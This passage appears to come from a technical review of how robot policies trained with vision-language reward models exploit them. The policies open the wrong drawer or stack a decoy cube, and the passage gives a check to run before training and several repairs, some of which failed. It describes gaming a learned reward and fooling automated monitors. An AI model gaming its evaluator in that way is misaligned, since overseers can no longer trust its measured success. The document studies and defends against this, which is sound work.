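| Outcome | Share before | Score | exp(score) | Share × exp(score) | Share after |
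|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 1.90 | 0.326 | 23% |
| Wrong drawer | 14.1% | 0.61 | 1.84 | 0.260 | 18% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.18 | 1.20 | 0.822 | 58% |

The last column shows each product divided by the total of the products, 1.408. Successes have the highest score, but the share of wrong-drawer failures grows almost as fast as theirs, because both groups gain share from the low-scoring failures.

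When 1/β is small, exp(x) is close to 1 + x, and the formula simplifies to

new share ≈ old share × [ 1 + (average score of the outcome − average score of all rollouts) / β ]

An outcome therefore becomes more common if its average score is above that of all rollouts. A wrong outcome can meet this condition even if it scores lower than success. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar relation in experiments with language models, where the damage from a wrongly rewarded answer depended on how much extra reward it earned and how often the model initially produced it.

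Luo and colleagues tested the formula on the individual scores of the 512 initial rollouts, with β set to match the increase in reward that training achieved. It predicted an increase of 9.7 points for success, close to the 10.0 measured over eight runs, but only 7.2 for wrong-drawer failures, where the measured increase was 10.2. Part of the gap may arise because the formula only accounts for changes in how often existing behaviour occurs, while training can also create new behaviour. The formula is also an approximation here because the algorithm limited the size of each update instead of solving this exact problem.

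### When success falls as well

In the second drawer study, the initial policy succeeded in 23.0% of rollouts and opened the wrong drawer in 16.6%. Robometer's average score was 0.63 for the successes and 0.70 for the wrong-drawer failures. Its average across all rollouts was 0.34, which implies an average of about 0.13 for the remaining failures. If each type of rollout is again given a constant score, the formula predicts the effect of stronger optimisation.

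| 1/β | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 23% | 17% |
| 5 | 45% | 46% |
| 20 | 25% | 75% |
| 50 | 4% | 96% |

At first, successes and wrong-drawer failures both increase by replacing weak failures. Once few weak failures remain, wrong-drawer failures can grow only by replacing successes. The training runs in this study stopped well before that point, with success up 8.4 points and wrong-drawer failures up 3.8.

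Luo and colleagues did reach the later stage in a simpler experiment. They left the robot's policy unchanged and trained only a selector, which chose among 24 fixed random inputs that made the policy act in different ways. In two runs with Robometer and the GRPO algorithm, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 and from 14 to 53 out of 64 rollouts, while successes fell from 12 to 4 and from 10 to 4. A monitor that tracked true success would have caught this failure, but not the one in the main study.

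### Stacking the wrong cube

The stacking task shows why it matters which rollouts an outcome replaces. The robot must put a bright red cube, the target, on a wooden block. The table also holds a decoy cube, which is either blue or nearly the same red as the target. The initial policy mostly chose a cube by its position instead of its colour, so whenever it chose one position more often, it chose the other less often. Rollouts that stack the decoy therefore mainly replace rollouts that stack the target, not the many rollouts in which the robot stacks nothing.

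Robometer happened to give higher scores to stacks made from one of the two positions, here called the second. Before training, Luo and colleagues used the initial policy's scores to predict what would happen in each arrangement. The table shows the results with the near-red decoy.

| Position of the target | Score for stacking the target | Score for stacking the decoy | Average of all rollouts | Decoy stacks before and after |
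|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 20% → 69% |
| Second | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 18% → 0% |

The decoy scored above the average for all rollouts in both arrangements, so comparing it with that average would have given a false alarm in the second. Comparing its score with the target's gave the right prediction both times. Training on true success removed the decoy stacks in both arrangements.

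A third arrangement kept the target in the first position but used the blue decoy in half of the rollouts. Robometer scored stacks of the blue cube at only 0.12 to 0.17, so in those rollouts the reward strongly favoured choosing the target's position. The policy applied the same position preference with both decoys and stopped stacking either one, as Luo and colleagues had predicted. Adding a decoy that Robometer could easily recognise as wrong had stopped the policy from exploiting one that Robometer couldn't.

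### Four steps before training

The formula needs only the initial policy's rollouts, so Luo and colleagues turned it into a check to run before training:

1. Run the initial policy once from each starting position in the test set.
2. Label each rollout as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every rollout with the reward that will be used in training.
4. Compare the average score of the wrong-object failures with the average for the rollouts they can replace. If it is higher, expect training to make them more common.

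In the drawer task, Robometer gave wrong-drawer failures an average reward of 0.61, compared with 0.32 across all rollouts, and RoboReward-8B gave them 0.95, compared with 0.79, so both rewards fail the check. The check's prediction was right in all nine studies in which Luo and colleagues trained the full policy, and they had made seven of the nine predictions before training. The check took 120 to 512 rollouts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. When no simulator is available, a person can label the rollouts from video. On videos of the initial policy controlling the Franka arm, wrong-drawer failures averaged 0.59, compared with 0.10 for all rollouts, so the check would have given a warning there too.

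The nine studies covered only two tasks. The check works only if somebody thinks of the wrong outcome in advance and the initial policy produces it. A behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 rollouts has about a 60% chance of not appearing in 512. To pick the right comparison for stacking, the tester also had to know that the policy chose cubes by position.

A reward that passes the check can also become less accurate as the policy changes, so it makes sense to repeat the four steps on the partly trained policy. Gupta and Joshi cite an automatic checker for language models that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one.

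### Scoring the scene with other objects put back

Wrong-drawer failures earn a high score because the images show an open drawer. Luo and colleagues removed that evidence by editing the scene. After each simulated rollout, their program restores the state at each of the eight frames that Robometer will receive, moves every object not named in the instruction back to its starting position, and renders the images again. Robometer then scores the new images with the usual instruction. In a wrong-drawer rollout, the arm appears to have pulled at nothing.

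This *re-rendered reward* lowered the average score of wrong-drawer failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27, while the average for successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61. Training then raised drawer success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9, which matches the results for true completion. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had raised decoy stacks to 69%, three runs with the re-rendered reward ended with no decoy stacks, and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the Franka arm, policies trained with the re-rendered reward opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for policies trained with the original Robometer reward. The two sets of policies succeeded about equally often.

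Rendering the images again without resetting the objects did not stop wrong-object failures from increasing in both tasks, so the improvement came from the reset.

The method needs a simulator, and a simulator can often measure success directly, as it did for the control. Re-rendering is therefore most useful when listing the objects an instruction names is easier than writing a success test for every task. Re-rendering also hides side effects. If the arm knocks over a glass that the instruction doesn't mention, the program stands the glass up again before Robometer scores the rollout.

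### Repairs that failed

Luo and colleagues also tried to remove the problem with simpler changes:

- *Training more gently* only slowed it. In the second drawer study, wrong-drawer failures had already risen by 0.7 points after 10 rounds, when success was up by 1.1, and both kept rising. The distance from the initial policy gave no warning either. In the main study, policies trained with Robometer ended about as far from it as those trained on true completion.
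- *Subtracting the score for the wrong instruction* made the ranking worse. The idea was to score each rollout for "open the middle drawer" and take away its score for "open the top drawer". But the second instruction raised the scores of rollouts that opened the middle drawer, so subtracting it penalised successes. A success then outscored a wrong-drawer failure with probability 0.19.
- *Paying nothing if any other object moved* punished normal behaviour. In 85 of the initial policy's 88 successes, the arm had shifted another drawer by more than 1 mm. Training with this rule reduced the number of successes from 88 to 25 out of 512.

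### Exploitation or a signal too weak to learn from

When training fails, the reward model may have rewarded the wrong behaviour or given too little guidance. Schroeder and colleagues distinguish these cases by comparing perceived and true success on each task. *Perceived success* is the highest progress the reward model reports during a rollout, averaged over rollouts. *True success* is calculated the same way from the simulator's reward.

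If perceived success is high and true success is low, the policy is exploiting the reward. This was the usual pattern when GPT-5 and the Gemini models supplied the reward. If both are low, the comparator correctly scores the robot as failing but doesn't help it improve. Schroeder and colleagues call these failures signal-limited, and most failures with their own model, SOLE-R1, were of this kind. The robot might hover near an object, or repeatedly tap a handle or grasp the same thing, while the progress score stays low.

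The team also reviewed 100 rollouts by hand and assigned each failure to its main cause. For GPT-5, 42% of the cases came from the reward model detecting a success that the images contradicted, compared with 38% for Gemini 3 Pro and 9% for SOLE-R1. SOLE-R1's errors came mostly from missed brief events (34%) and unclear object states (29%).

Removing the written reasoning from SOLE-R1's training made the scores flatter and noisier, and the additional failures were mostly signal-limited. Removing either the general exercises in spatial reasoning or the real failed attempts led to more exploitation. A team that finds exploitation should therefore stop training and correct the reward. Demonstrations, a better camera view or more frequent scoring may be enough if the signal is merely weak.

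Comparing perceived and true success would not have exposed the wrong-drawer failures, because both rose in that study. Finding them required counting each type of failure.

### False successes during practice

Liang and colleagues, who built Robometer, counted reward errors while a physical arm practised taking a bowl out of a dish rack. RoboReward signalled success 51 times and was wrong 45 times, often because the arm had moved some other object. Robometer signalled success 18 times and was right every time.

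The policy trained with RoboReward still improved. This fits the tilt formula, since success and a wrong outcome can both become more common as long as both score higher than the other failures. False successes were more damaging in the two-stage task, where the arm had to put corn in a pot and then add the lid. The initial policy tended to drop the corn beside the pot. RoboReward often gave this 5 out of 5, and the system moved on to the lid. The trained policy kept dropping corn in various parts of the dish rack, and its success rate did not improve.

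Robometer had a perfect record with the bowl, which looks different from the objects around it, and gave low scores to the blue cube, which looked different from the red one. It had trouble with the near-red cube and made errors with the drawers, which differ mainly in their position. A reward model can therefore be safe to optimise in one scene and unsafe in another, even on the same type of robot.

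### Ensembles

An ensemble scores each rollout with several comparators and uses, for example, their average or lowest score. This helps if the comparators make different mistakes. Luo and colleagues mention ensembles as an existing defence but did not test whether one would have prevented the wrong-drawer failures.

Averaging Robometer with RoboReward-8B would probably not have helped, judging by the reported figures. The two models' averages for wrong-drawer failures, 0.61 and 0.95, combine to 0.78, and their overall averages combine to about 0.56. The combined reward fails the four-step check, as each model does alone. Both models are versions of Qwen3-VL, which may be one reason they confuse the same drawers. Models from different developers can also share errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of language-model judges in which nine leading models together provided about as much information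 as two independent votes.

A related idea is to reduce the reward when a comparator is uncertain. In their survey, Liang and colleagues describe RARM, a reward model that does this, but note that nobody has tested whether its confidence falls when the result isn't visible to the camera. This approach also helps little when the model is confident but wrong.

### Human spot checks

A person who watches rollouts can detect exploitation that no automatic score reveals, but a small random sample may not be enough. In the drawer task, wrong-drawer failures rose from about 14% to 25%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size at the usual 5% significance level, a person would need to label about 200 rollouts from before training and 200 from after.

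Watching the highest-scoring rollouts is much more efficient. Luo and colleagues pooled 20,992 rollouts from the second drawer study and ranked them by Robometer's score. Thirteen of the top 16 were wrong-drawer failures, so a person could have found the problem in minutes. Singh and colleagues applied the same principle when training a physical arm, by asking the user about the states their classifier rated highest.

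The opposite approach is to use the reward model to determine when a person should intervene. The survey describes one such system, Reward-DAgger, which uses Robometer. This reduces the time a person spends watching, but a rollout that Robometer wrongly scores as a success may never trigger a request for help.

### Refitting the reward

Of these defences, refitting has the best evidence from robot experiments. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, a physical arm learned all three tasks when the success classifier was updated during training, but none when it stayed fixed.

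Luo and colleagues tested a related repair in simulation. They trained a small classifier on 384 drawer rollouts labelled by the simulator. Three quarters of the rollouts came from policies at various stages of development, including some that had been optimising a learned reward. They then froze the classifier and used its output as the reward in the second drawer study. Success rose by 15.8 points and wrong-drawer failures fell by 1.2, whereas with Robometer success rose by 8.4 and wrong-drawer failures rose by 3.8. Multiplying the classifier's output by Robometer's score gave almost the same result as using the classifier alone, so on this task the large reward model was unnecessary once a few hundred labelled rollouts were available.

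A large model can also learn from new failures and remain usable for many tasks. Robometer trained its model further on RoboFAC, a collection of about 11,000 recordings of robot failures and corrections. On this collection, Kendall's τ, the ranking score used in the paper's other tests, rose from 0.44 to 0.80, and the average gap between the final scores of successes and failures roughly doubled. The paper did not train a policy with the updated model, so it is unknown whether that model would be harder to exploit.

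The new recordings also have to include failures in which the robot performs the requested action on another object in the same scene, as Luo and colleagues recommend. More recordings of an arm missing every handle would improve Robometer's overall accuracy but wouldn't teach it to tell the middle drawer from the upper one.
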